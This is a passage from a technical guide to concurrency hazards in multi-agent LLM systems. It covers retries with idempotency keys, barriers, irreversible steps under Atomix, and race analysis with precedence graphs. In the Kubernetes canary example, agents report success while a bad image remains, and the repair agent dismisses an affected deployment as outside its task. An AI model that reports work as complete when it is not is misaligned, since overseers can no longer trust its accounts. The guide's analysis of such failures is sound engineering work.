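| It is waiting in a queue and goes through a minute later | £300 | £600 | £600 | £300 |

Looking for the payment before retrying is called *verify-before-retry*. It prevents a second payment when the first has already gone through. But if the first request is still queued, the agent finds no payment and pays again, and then the queued request goes through too. The "no payment" result was correct when the service returned it, but it went stale, as any check can.

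An *idempotency key* is a label that identifies the intended payment, such as "invoice-1047". The agent's software sends the same key with every attempt. The service records the key with the payment, and if a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. This works whichever request arrives first.

The idempotency key has to stay the same across retries. If the model generates a new key for each attempt, the service can't detect duplicate payments, so the agent's software should create the key, just as it should supply version numbers. The key also has to differ between payments. If it consists of only the supplier and the amount, the service will treat next month's £300 invoice as a repeat and leave it unpaid. The service has to record the key and make the payment in one indivisible operation, and keep the key until no more retries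 can arrive.

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the agent can still check whether the original request took effect before retrying. It must first wait until that request can no longer go through, for example because its expiry time has passed. If nothing rules out a late arrival, a reviewer should have the plan stop after the timeout and ask a person.

An action that is idempotent by itself may still need a key, because retrying it can do harm when another actor's step comes between the two runs. B2, for example, fills *street* and *city* from *address*, and running it twice in a row gives the same table as running it once. But suppose the first reply gets lost and the retry runs after C3 has moved customers to the new application, which does not write *address*. If a customer has corrected her street there in the meantime, the retry replaces the correction with her old street.

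### Results that arrive twice or in the wrong order

Subagent B checks for empty fields at 10:31 and again at 10:33. Between the checks, a customer places an order through the old application, so the first check finds no empty fields and the second finds one. If the network delays the first reply until after the second, an agent that trusts whichever reply arrived last drops the column. Each result therefore needs the time or version of the data it describes, so that software can discard a result older than the one the agent already has.

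A result may be out of date even though nothing in it shows this. In an example from *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), one subagent reports that a program's tests pass, and then another subagent's clean-up changes the program. The report is still in the main agent's context, but it no longer applies to the current code.

*Async-RBench* tests how a main agent handles such results. Its 200 tasks, in eight groups, cover situations such as old results, repeated results and failed subagents. Subagents work in parallel, and the test software holds back each result until a set condition is met, such as the main agent receiving an earlier result, so each agent tested meets the event in roughly the same situation. A hidden list sets out what the agent must change, keep, avoid and check again. The score, from 0 to 100, weights the agent's response and the final outcome equally.

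The nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1. They did worst on repeated results, averaging 8.6, and on failed subagents, averaging 12.2. In one repeated-result task, the main agent has already added a subagent's finished work to an application when the completion message arrives again, and it should not build everything a second time. Zeng and colleagues also told three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result. This raised scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and took 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls.

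An agent scores zero if it ends its run before the decisive result arrives, so part of the low average may come from agents that stopped too soon. The tested models are fairly recent and include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not the strongest models available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

### A cancelled step that keeps running

The approver spots a mistake at 10:05, and the lead agent cancels the backup and starts a new one. But the old copying job cannot receive a cancellation, so it runs too long, and both jobs write to the same backup file. The result may be a mixture that nobody can restore.

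*Agentao* passes a cancellation on only to tools that support it, but logs an outcome for every call. The log could therefore show a call to any other tool as cancelled while its work continues. Even a tool that stops immediately may leave its work half done. For example, B2 could stop after filling 900,000 of the table's 2 million rows.

For each long step, a reviewer can ask what happens after a cancellation and how the agent will know the work has stopped. Writing the new backup to a new file would also make the old job harmless, apart from the disk space it uses.

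### Joint steps and barriers

B4 depends on the work of all three subagents. The copy must be complete, the rows must have passed B3, and the old application must have stopped. The plan needs a *barrier*, a point that no actor may pass until every named actor has reached it. Without one, B4 can run before another actor has done a step that B4 relies on.

A barrier for three subagents can open too early if it counts any three "done" messages, because one subagent may report twice. It should wait for a message from each subagent by name. It also needs a time limit, or a crashed subagent will hold up the others forever.

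Agents that choose when to stop waiting for information often answer too soon. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Silo-Bench*, where they split the data for simple computations among 2 to 100 agents. For example, each agent holds some of the numbers, and together they have to find the largest. The agents exchange messages in rounds, and each submits its answer whenever it chooses. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three openly available models, succeeded in 36.9% of cases.

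Liu and colleagues analysed the logs of about 300 runs and found that in 112 of them (37.2%), an agent submitted its answer before it had reached the number of peers that the task required. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted 208 after contacting 28 of them, when the correct answer was 114.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency in groups of agents, traces these submissions to missing barriers. It adds the share of runs with premature submission to the share with conflicting answers (29.9%) and attributes 67.1% of the failures to concurrency. But these are shares of all the analysed runs, not of the failures, and 67 runs had both faults. Counting each run once gives 135 runs, or about 45% of those analysed.

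The cause is also less certain than Yang and colleagues suggest. Liu and colleagues saw explicit synchronization checkpoints in successful runs, but they didn't rerun the failing ones with barriers added. A barrier would have stopped the agent that had contacted only 28 peers, but it would not have helped in the 86 runs (28.6%) in which agents had all the data and calculated wrongly.

*Async-RBench* comes closer to a direct test. In one setting, the main agent receives each subagent's result as it arrives. In the other, it receives all the results together after every subagent has finished, which is effectively a barrier. The nine agents completed an average of 29.7% of the tasks with the barrier and 26.0% without it. The gap is only about seven tasks in 200, but all nine did better with the barrier, and eight used fewer tokens.

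### Irreversible steps while another branch can still fail

Suppose B4 correctly waits for C4 and drops the *address* column at 10:35. At 10:36 the new application starts to crash, and the shop wants to go back to the old one, which cannot run without that column. B4 was EARLY because it ran before the shop could be sure that it would not need the old application.

Atomix, a program described by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, is meant to prevent this. It sits between agents and their tools and separates making a call from settling it, which means accepting its effects as final. A developer groups the calls whose effects must stand or fall together. Each tool also needs an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resources a call reads and changes and states whether anyone can undo it. Atomix then handles each call according to how reversible it is:

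| Effect | Example | During the group | If the group succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Makes the call at once | Lets the reservation stand | Cancels the reservation |
| Can wait | Change to a local file | Stores the change | Applies the change | Discards the change |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | Holds the call and reports it as queued | Sends the email | Discards the email |

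Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other two bookings and never sends the email. A method that only undoes actions afterwards could cancel the bookings but could not recall an email the agent had already sent.

Before a group can settle, all its calls must have returned or stopped, and the software that coordinates the agents seals the group so that nothing can join it. Atomix then checks that no earlier work can still interfere. Each group *T* has a number *e(T)* that gives its place in the order, and each resource *r* has a marker called its frontier. The group may settle only when

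frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

The coordinating software may move a frontier up to *e* only after every lower-numbered group that uses the resource has settled or failed. If groups 4 and 7 both change the same hotel booking, group 7 waits for group 4, but a group that deals with a different hotel doesn't have to wait. Atomix also cancels and retries a group if something the group read has since changed.

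In the migration, this helps only if the developer groups the steps correctly. B4 changes the orders table and C4 changes the cluster configuration. If they were in separate groups and no adapter recorded that the old application uses *address*, the steps would share no resource, and Atomix could let B4 go first. If they are in the same group, Atomix holds B4 until the group settles. The developer can also add their own test before settlement, such as checking that the new application has run for an hour without crashing.

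Holding a call back is another way a call can be accepted without taking effect. The agent sees that its email is "queued" and continues before the email is sent, so no later step in the same group can depend on the recipient having read it.

### How well Atomix worked

Most of the tests made things go wrong on purpose. In one, Mohammadi and colleagues had agents prepare 500 emails that should not be sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen another plan. The table shows how many still reached a real test mailbox.

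| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods that hold messages back did equally well after the researchers adapted them to the email tool. Atomix's advantage over these two is shorter code, about 17 lines per tool instead of 30 to 50.

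Another test used 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind with Atomix, 53% (one task fewer) by restoring a saved state, and at most 7% with six other methods. When failures came in bursts of three and affected about 12% of calls overall, the agent finished 67% with Atomix and 60% with no protection. So how much Atomix helps depends heavily on how failures occur.

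Mohammadi and colleagues also tested lost replies and repeated calls separately, at a rate of 10%. With lost replies, the agent finished 63% of the tasks with Atomix and 30% without protection. With repeated calls, it finished 67% with Atomix and 73% without. The repeats apparently seldom spoiled these tasks, perhaps because cancelling the same order twice leaves it cancelled. In an artificial test with repeats at 30%, the success rate was 100% with Atomix and 12% to 18% with the other methods.

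The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1, but this matters less than it would in tests of the models, because Atomix works outside the model. Its operating conditions matter more. It runs as a single process on one computer, and it can't control a call that bypasses its adapters. If an adapter names too few resources, conflicting changes can get through, which happened in 66 of 200 trials. Naming too many resources was safe, though it can make groups wait unnecessarily. If the coordinating software moves a frontier too soon, groups settle in the wrong order, and if it never moves the frontier, they wait indefinitely.

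When a group contains two irreversible effects, Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the effects are two emails, and the first goes out but the second fails permanently, the group is half finished and Atomix can only record which part went through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program can fix this from outside the tools. A reviewer can reduce the problem by allowing at most one irreversible step per group and putting it last.

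### How well models keep time

The guide word LATE applies when an agent misses an outside deadline because its model thinks for too long. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and a clock that keeps running while the model generates text. One task is to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and to order one if nobody has answered after three minutes.

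GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but solved none of the time-dependent tasks. It solved 2.3% of them with low effort and 5.2% with minimal effort, although its overall score was much lower at those settings. The best model on these tasks, a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 8.5%. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 had therefore failed the tasks it gained because it was too slow, but it still failed about two thirds of the tasks with the clock stopped.

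Some tasks need several actions within a short time, which the test software couldn't carry out in parallel, so the scores probably understate what the models could do. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The trade-off will remain as long as more reasoning takes more time.

Planning around delays is a separate skill. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong et al., 2025) tests agents in a simulated kitchen, where a patty takes several steps to cook and a good cook cuts the lettuce in the meantime. GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with delays. But the tasks with delays also included longer recipes such as soup, and in both sets the agent failed mostly because it broke the kitchen's rules or misunderstood the goal. Poor timing therefore can't explain the whole 36-point gap.

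GPT-4o is an old model, and *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports much better results on the kitchen tasks with delays. Qwen3-235B completed 31% of the tasks when it worked step by step, as GPT-4o had, and 72% to 82% with graph-based planning methods. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the original test allowed 1.5 times the minimum number of steps and the newer one allowed three times the minimum. On a task that needs 21 steps, the simpler graph method took 37 on average, which is more than the 31 the original test would have allowed.

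When a deadline matters, a plan can use ordinary software to enforce it instead of relying on the model's sense of time. The software can start a three-minute timer and order the cab if no answer has arrived. In the migration, the routing service could reject any request to switch customers over that arrives after noon, when the database engineer goes off duty, even if subagent C sent it at 11:59.

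## Parallel agents that read and write the same things

Even if every call in the migration returned promptly and no reply got lost, the subagents could still corrupt each other's work by reading and changing the same things in an unlucky order. Database engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s and have a method for determining which orders are safe. The method also works for agents, within limits.

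### Lost updates, stale reads and write skew

The two clerks' error with the stock sheet, where the later save wiped out the earlier one, is called a *lost update*. Yang and colleagues describe a coding version in which one agent speeds up a function in utils.py while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. Each agent saves the whole file, so the later save overwrites the other agent's work.

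A *stale read* happens when an actor relies on a value that has changed since the actor read it. In another example from Yang and colleagues, an agent reads utils.py, finds a function called f_A and writes a new file, main.py, that calls it. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function to func_A, so main.py calls a function that no longer exists.

*Write skew* happens when two actors read overlapping facts, each changes a different thing, and the two changes together break a rule that either change alone would have kept. Suppose a company needs at least one of two servers running, and a separate agent manages each server. To save electricity, both agents first confirm that the other server is running, then each switches off its own, which leaves both servers off. Neither agent overwrote anything, so a check for overwritten work would not find the problem.

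### Serial orders and the precedence graph

A concurrent run is *serializable* if its outcome is the same as if the actors had run one after another in some order. The server run is not serializable because it ended with both servers off. If either agent had finished before the other started, the later one would have found the other server off and left its own running.

Comparing a run with every serial order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Database engineers instead use a *precedence graph*, which has one point for each actor. For each pair of steps by different actors that touch the same thing, where at least one step changes it, the reviewer draws an arrow from the actor whose step came first to the other actor. An arrow from X to Y means that X has to come before Y in any serial order that explains the run.

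| X's step | Y's later step | Why X has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the thing | Reads it | Y saw X's change |
| Reads the thing | Changes it | X saw the value from before Y's change |
| Changes the thing | Changes it again | Y's value is the one that remains |

If the arrows form a loop, no serial order fits them, because X would have to come before Y and Y before X. If there is no loop, at least one serial order follows all the arrows and gives the same result as the concurrent run. In the server example, each agent checked the other's server before the other agent switched it off, so there is an arrow in each direction, which forms a loop.

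A loop is a warning, but it may be harmless if one of its arrows comes from a change that doesn't affect the other agent's plan. *CoAgent* gives the example of an agent adding a line to a log file that another agent has already scanned. This produces an arrow even though the scanning agent's plan doesn't depend on the new line.

A run without a loop can also go wrong. Suppose the agent that renames f_A never looks for code that uses it. The only arrow then runs from the agent writing main.py to the agent renaming the function, because the first read utils.py before the second changed it. The run therefore gives the same result as writing main.py first and renaming the function afterwards. The careless rename breaks main.py in that serial order too, so concurrency isn't the cause.

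The example becomes a race if the renaming agent does search the project for uses of f_A, but before main.py exists. This adds an arrow in the other direction and completes a cycle. Either serial order would now have worked, because the renaming agent would have found main.py and corrected it, or the agent writing main.py would have read the new name.

Serializability is also not enough for the orders migration, because none of the six serial orders of its three subagents is safe. If subagent B finishes before C starts, B4 drops *address* while the old application still needs it. If C runs before B, the new columns don't exist yet when C1 runs. The plan works only if C2 to C4 run between B3 and B4. Serializability therefore suits agents with separate tasks that could run in any order. *CoAgent* restricts its guarantee to such agents, excluding subagents started by the same parent, and assumes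 that every serial order would give each agent a workable starting point. When subagents depend on one another, a reviewer also has to write down which steps must come before others.

### A bad image in a Kubernetes cluster

*CoAgent* describes a measured run in which two agents worked on the same live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes manages applications across many machines. For each application, it keeps a record called a *deployment* that specifies the packaged program to run (the *image*) and the number of copies.

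Agent A, the repair agent, had a task from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research collection of cluster incidents. A faulty update had put the wrong image on an unknown number of deployments, and the agent had to find and repair them all. The three affected deployments were geo, profile and reservation.

Agent B, the canary agent, had to prepare a *canary* of geo, a trial copy of the service that receives a small share of real traffic before a wider release. The agent had to look up the image geo was using and create a deployment, geo-canary, with the same image. The deployment would run zero copies until the next release.

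| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | geo and two other deployments have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments | It finds three to repair |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates geo-canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent repairs its three deployments | geo has the good image, but the canary does not |

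Both agents reported success. No alarm went off, because the canary wasn't running yet. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent customers to the bad image.

The agents' write sets had nothing in common. The repair agent changed three existing deployments, and the canary agent created a new one. Some agent systems, such as Claude Code, tell parallel agents to work on separate files, and these two agents already followed the equivalent rule for a cluster. The trouble came from what they read. The repair agent relied on a list of deployments that the canary agent then added to, and the canary agent relied on an image that the repair agent then replaced. The precedence graph has a loop:

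```
                 listed the deployments before
                 the canary agent added one
  Repair agent  ------------------------------>  Canary agent
                <------------------------------
                 read geo's image before
                 the repair agent replaced it
```

This is a form of write skew. The only difference from the server case is that geo-canary didn't exist when the repair agent made its list, so the list had no entry for the agent to recheck. Database engineers call an item that appears after the list is made a *phantom*.

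*CoAgent* argues that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when it ran. That is true of the four steps in the loop, but not of the whole run. Before finishing, the repair agent listed the deployments again, and this time the list included the bad canary that the race had created. The agent decided that the canary was outside the incident. That judgement was questionable, because the agent's task was to find every affected deployment. A more careful agent might have checked the canary's image and repaired it.

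### The six possible orders

Like the two clerks, each agent reads once and then writes once, so the four operations can interleave in six ways. In the table, "list" and "repair" belong to the repair agent, and "read" and "create" belong to the canary agent.

| Order of the operations | Canary's final image | Why |
|---|---|---|
| list, repair, read, create | Good | The canary agent reads the repaired image |
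| list, read, repair, create | Bad | The canary agent uses the old image, and the list lacks the canary |
| list, read, create, repair (the measured run) | Bad | The same |
| read, list, repair, create | Bad | The same |
| read, list, create, repair | Bad | The same |
| read, create, list, repair | Good | The list includes the canary, so the repair agent fixes it |

Only the two serial orders, at the top and bottom of the table, are safe. In each of the other four, the canary agent reads geo's image before the repair, and the repair agent makes its list before the canary exists.

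Either stale read would be harmless alone. In the top row, the repair agent's list goes out of date when the canary appears, but the canary already has the good image. In the bottom row, the image that the canary agent read goes out of date, but the repair agent finds the canary and fixes it. A reviewer who examines each read separately can therefore miss the fault, as with the customer's lost correction in the migration.

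Four of the six orders fail, but the orders are not equally likely, so the probability of a failure depends on when the agents start and how long each takes between its read and its write. The canary agent took 1.6 seconds, and the repair agent took more than 3.7. The canary therefore ends up with the bad image if the canary agent reads geo between 1.6 seconds before the repair agent's list and the repair, a window of more than 5.3 seconds. Two agents that start together will probably fall inside this window, and two that start several minutes apart will miss it.

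Running the agents in parallel took 31.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds one after the other, so the time saved was about 18 seconds. *CoAgent* tested ten pairs of tasks in this way, with ten trials of each. Without coordination, only 13% of the trials ended in a state that one of the serial orders could have produced. This is not a failure rate for ordinary work, because the researchers designed the second task in each pair to collide with the first. (The section on locks, separate copies and undo covers *CoAgent*'s remedy, which notifies an agent when something it has read changes.)

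### Are failures of coordination really races?

Someone writing an incident report could easily put the canary run down to poor communication, since neither agent told the other what it was doing. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures attributed to poor communication are really concurrency failures. They point to the long gap between an agent's reading and acting, which gives other agents plenty of time to change what it read. They conclude that developers should build in protection against conflicts from the start, instead of relying on prompts that tell agents to coordinate.

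Yang and colleagues apply the argument to messages as well as files. For example, one agent sends out a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third starts work on the original plan before it reads the correction. They treat each agent's mailbox as shared state, so they classify the third agent's action as a stale read rather than a breakdown in communication. They limit the claim to agents that share state that can change, and accept that agents with separate inputs may be held back more by weak reasoning or planning.

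Yang and colleagues argue that however good the model is, a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows. A simple calculation supports this. If each pair of agents has a 5% chance of a conflict, independently of the other pairs, the chance of at least one conflict is 5% with two agents, 40% with five (10 pairs) and 90% with ten (45 pairs). But a lead agent that divides the work well can reduce the 5%, and some conflicts are as harmless as the extra line in the log file.

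Their main evidence comes from two studies of agent failures. Liu and colleagues studied agents that each hold part of the data. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the logs of more than 200 runs from popular multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, a classification known as MAST.

| Reported failure | Study | Figure | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
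|---|---|---|---|
| An agent submits its answer too soon | Liu and colleagues | 37.2% | Missing barriers |
| Agents submit different answers | Liu and colleagues | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time |
| A team does worse than one agent with all the data | Liu and colleagues | Up to 100% of the single agent's success lost | Concurrency costs that grow with the team |
| Misalignment between agents | Cemri and colleagues | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |

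The causes in the last column are Yang and colleagues' interpretation. They call it a conceptual mapping and leave stricter testing to later work.

They also cite systems that improved after developers added some form of concurrency control. The most relevant is CAID, a system for coding agents, which they report solved 63.3% of its tasks when agents worked in separate copies of the project, 55.5% when the agents shared one copy, and 57.2% with a single agent. This suggests that sharing a workspace did harm, but CAID also checked the changes when it merged the copies, so part of the gain may come from the checks. The other examples are weaker evidence. CodeR solved 22% of its tasks with a graph of task dependencies and 10% without it, but removing the graph also removes information about how to divide the work. MegaAgent took 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505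 seconds when they did not, which shows that parallel work is faster but not that races cause errors.

### What the failure counts contain

Liu and colleagues' experiment left little room for races. Nobody changed the agents' data during the run, and messages and files from one round reached the other agents only at the start of the next, so all the agents began each round with a consistent picture. An agent could still stop too soon, as the last section described, but it did so by its own choice, not because another agent had changed something it relied on.

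In one setting of the experiment, agents shared files, and a later save overwrote an earlier one. If conflicts over shared state were the main problem, agents should have done worst in this setting. DeepSeek-V3.1 did, succeeding 31.5% of the time, compared with 38.9% with direct messages and 40.4% with messages to everyone. But the other two models did slightly better with shared files than with messages to everyone. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents mainly failed to combine the information they had received into a correct answer. Three researchers, including Yang, worked on both papers, so the two explanations of the same figures come partly from the same people.

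The 100% figure also means less than it seems to, because it measures the team's loss relative to the success rate of one agent that has all the data. On the hardest tasks, with data for 50 agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded only 26.7% of the time, and the team never did. The figure counts losses from every cause, including arithmetic errors and unclear messages.

MAST is harder to interpret because none of the six failure types in its category of misalignment between agents refers to two agents changing the same thing, or to information going out of date. The six types are restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.

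*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to classify agent failures, puts 32.3% of them in the category. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, the two types that sound most like a missed change, account for 2.7 percentage points of that. The paper gives figures for five of the six types, which add up to 19.1 points. That leaves about 13 points for the sixth, acting against one's own reasoning. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes this type as an inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour, and a single agent working alone can fail this way.

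Such labels can still hide races. Someone reading a log may see that an agent used the wrong function name but not notice that another agent renamed the function twenty seconds earlier. They might then record the failure as drifting from the task or ignoring another agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST gave their agents a shared workspace, so conflicts were possible. But several of the systems used an assembly line or a supervising agent. On an assembly line, one agent usually finishes before the next begins, which leaves less opportunity for races.

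The MAST figure therefore includes an unknown number of races. Someone could estimate the number by defining a race and relabelling each failure from the logs. The new labels would also need checking. When three people first applied a draft of MAST to the same five runs, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after Cemri and colleagues refined the definitions. Yang and colleagues assign causes to whole categories and do not test their labels in a comparable way.

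Cemri and colleagues do support part of the broader argument. They suspect that better models alone will not fix these systems, because many failures come from how people organise the agents. Changing the roles and structure of one system, ChatDev, improved its results by 15.6%, though it still often failed. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so some of the failures may not occur with newer ones.

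### Two programmers with separate copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation more directly. Two coding agents start from the same version of an open-source project, and each must add a different feature. Each works in its own copy and can message the other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The 652 tasks come from 12 projects, and people wrote the tests. The two features are always compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict in the code.

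Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. This supports Yang and colleagues, since the models could often do the work alone but failed more often when two agents did it at once. Each agent built on a version of the project that its partner was changing, the condition that produces stale reads.

The messages made merge conflicts significantly less common but did not measurably increase the success rate. A merge conflict usually means that both agents changed the same lines, which they could avoid by agreeing who would edit which part of a file. When an agent opened with a plan, 29.4% of the runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% when it did not. But changes to separate lines can still contradict each other. In one run, the agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values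 that their code would use, and the combined program failed. The canary agents had the same problem with their deployments, because their separate changes relied on some of the same facts.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned a cause to each:

| Cause | Share | What happened | Would it remain if the agents worked in turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent announced its changes, but its partner worked as if they would not exist | Probably not, since the partner would find the changes in the code |
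| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised | Often, though the partner could notice the missing code |
| Communication | 26% | The agents left out information or did not answer questions | Sometimes, if the code itself does not supply the answer |

The last column is an inference from the descriptions, and Khatua and colleagues did not test it. It suggests that concurrency contributed to many of the failures but that weak cooperation also contributed. In one expectation failure, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put the related code. Both messages arrived, but the agent then wrote its changes as if the partner's code would not be there. A warning about the change might not have helped, because the agent already had the information it needed.

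The comparison with a single agent can't separate these causes, because the single agent knows both features from the start, while each member of the pair knows only its own. The drop from about 50% to 25% therefore combines the effects of working at the same time and dividing the knowledge.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would occur without interference, since each extra agent can make its own mistakes. If the two agents failed independently, each would succeed about 83% of the time, and the expected rates would be 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates are lower, so the agents probably interfered with one another, possibly because of conflicting changes or the growing number of messages each agent had to follow.

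### Running the same agents one after another

Running the same agents on the same tasks in parallel and then in sequence separates these explanations. *CoAgent* did this with its ten pairs. Only the timing changed, so the drop in correct results must come from the interleaving. This is better evidence that races damage agents' work than any of the failure categories, although the hand-built pairs cannot show how often such damage occurs.

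A reviewer can use the same comparison after a parallel run fails, if the team can restore the starting state or has a test environment. If running the agents in a serial order also gives a wrong result, the agents or their instructions are at fault, or the plan needs an order that nobody wrote down. If the serial runs succeed and the parallel ones keep failing, a race is the likely cause.

One rerun in each setting proves little, because a model may act differently each time. For example, three of ten parallel runs might fail while all ten serial runs succeed. If timing made no difference, all three failures would still be in the parallel runs about one time in ten, so the reviewer would need more runs. With five parallel failures and no serial ones, that probability falls to under 2%.

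## Finding the dangerous orders in a plan before it runs

Rerunning agents one after another can show that a race caused a failure, but only after it has happened. Someone approving a plan has to find the dangerous orders from the written steps. Checking every possible order works only for very small plans.

### Why listing every order fails

Suppose two agents have five steps each, and every step happens in an instant. Ten steps can stand in 10! orders, about 3.6 million, but each agent keeps to its own sequence. Every real interleaving therefore appears 5! × 5! = 14,400 times among the 10! orders, once for each way of shuffling the agents' own steps. Dividing leaves 252. For *m* agents with n₁, n₂, … nₘ steps, the number of interleavings is

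(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × nₘ!).

Three agents with ten steps each can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways. A reviewer who judged one order per second nonstop would need about 176,000 years. This count is too low, because real steps take time and overlap. Counting the start and end of each step as separate events raises the number of interleavings in the orders migration from 34,650 to about 9.5 billion.

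Most of these orders differ in ways that don't matter. If subagent A checks the free disk space just before subagent C looks up the table's columns, swapping the two steps makes no difference because neither changes anything. Order matters only between steps that could be joined by an arrow in the precedence graph. Three agents with ten steps each have 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 pairs of steps from different agents, and in many plans only a few of these pairs share anything. The number of pairs also grows much more slowly than the number of interleavings. With twenty steps each, three agents have 1,200 pairs, while the number of interleavings has 27 digits.

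### How many steps a typical race involves

A list of pairs is a good starting point only if most races arise among a few steps. The best evidence on this comes from programs that people wrote. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) studied 105 concurrency bugs from four large programs (MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice). A concurrency bug is a fault that appears only under some orders of a program's threads, the parts that run at the same time. For each bug, they worked out the smallest set of events whose order is enough to trigger it every time.

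In 101 of the 105 bugs, the events that triggered the bug belonged to at most two threads, although the servers can run hundreds. In 92% of the bugs, a particular order of at most four events was enough to trigger the bug. An event here means reading or writing memory, or taking or releasing a resource such as a lock.

Of the 105 bugs, 31 were deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another, or a thread waits for itself, and never continue. In 51 of the other 74, programmers had wrongly assumed that nothing would come between two of a thread's actions, and in 24 they had wrongly assumed that one event would come before another. Three bugs fit both descriptions, and two fit neither. The migration contains both mistakes. A customer's correction can come between B2, which copies the old address, and B4, which deletes it. B4 can also run too early, before C4 shuts down the old application.

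Of the 74 bugs, 22 needed two events to trigger them, 33 needed three, 12 needed four and seven needed more. A reviewer who looked at each pair of steps by itself would see the whole trigger for fewer than a third of them. After listing the pairs, the reviewer therefore has to search for combinations of pairs.

*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in very different software. Of the 200 bugs it examined from the core of the Linux operating system, 98.5% needed only one or two threads to trigger them. But 27.5% appeared only when a particular interrupt occurred, which is a hardware signal that can arrive at almost any moment. Customer orders are like interrupts in the shop's migration, because they can arrive at any time and aren't on anyone's list of steps.

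These figures describe bugs that people managed to explain and fix. Lu and colleagues searched bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock" and kept reports with a clear cause, which probably favours simple bugs. They warn against applying the results to all concurrent programs.

A thread runs fixed code, but an agent chooses its next step from what it has just seen, so a change in the order can also change the steps. A thread usually reads one variable at a time, but a single call in step B2 touches 2 million rows, so it conflicts with almost anyone else who uses the table. Nobody seems to have made the same count for agents. Until someone does, it makes sense to start the search with two actors and at most four events, but not to end it there.

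### Conflict-pair review

A conflict pair is two steps of different actors that touch the same thing, at least one of them changing it, with no forced order between them. A reviewer can work from the pairs in six steps:

1. List what each step reads and changes. Include whatever a program reads and changes while it runs because of the step. Add every actor that uses the same things without having a list, such as customers, scheduled jobs and other teams.
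2. Mark the forced orders, both within each agent's list and wherever a mechanism such as a barrier makes one agent wait for another.
3. Extract the conflict pairs. A short program can compare the lists.
4. Ask about each pair with the guide words. What if this step comes BEFORE the other, or AFTER it? What if it starts too EARLY, while the other is half done? What can change if it comes LATE, and what can happen during it if it takes TOO LONG?
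5. Look for loops, in which several pairs do harm together.
6. Record the forced order or guard that each hazard needs, then repeat the review on the changed plan.

The migration has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 pairs of steps from different subagents. According to the plan's lists, only four of these pairs conflict. B2 and B4 both change the table's columns, so each conflicts with A2, which copies the whole table, and with C1, which looks up the columns.

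The most dangerous pair, B4 and C4, is missing because nothing in the lists connects C4 with *address*. The lists cover the steps but not the programs that the steps start and stop.

The reviewer therefore adds two actors, both customers who can place or change orders any number of times. One uses the old application, which reads and writes *address*, and the other uses the new application, which reads and writes *street* and *city*. New orders also add rows to the table, so each application conflicts with A2 and with all four of subagent B's steps. The two applications conflict with each other because a customer may order through one and look at the order through the other. This adds 11 conflict pairs over the orders table, bringing the total to 15 out of 73 possible pairs.

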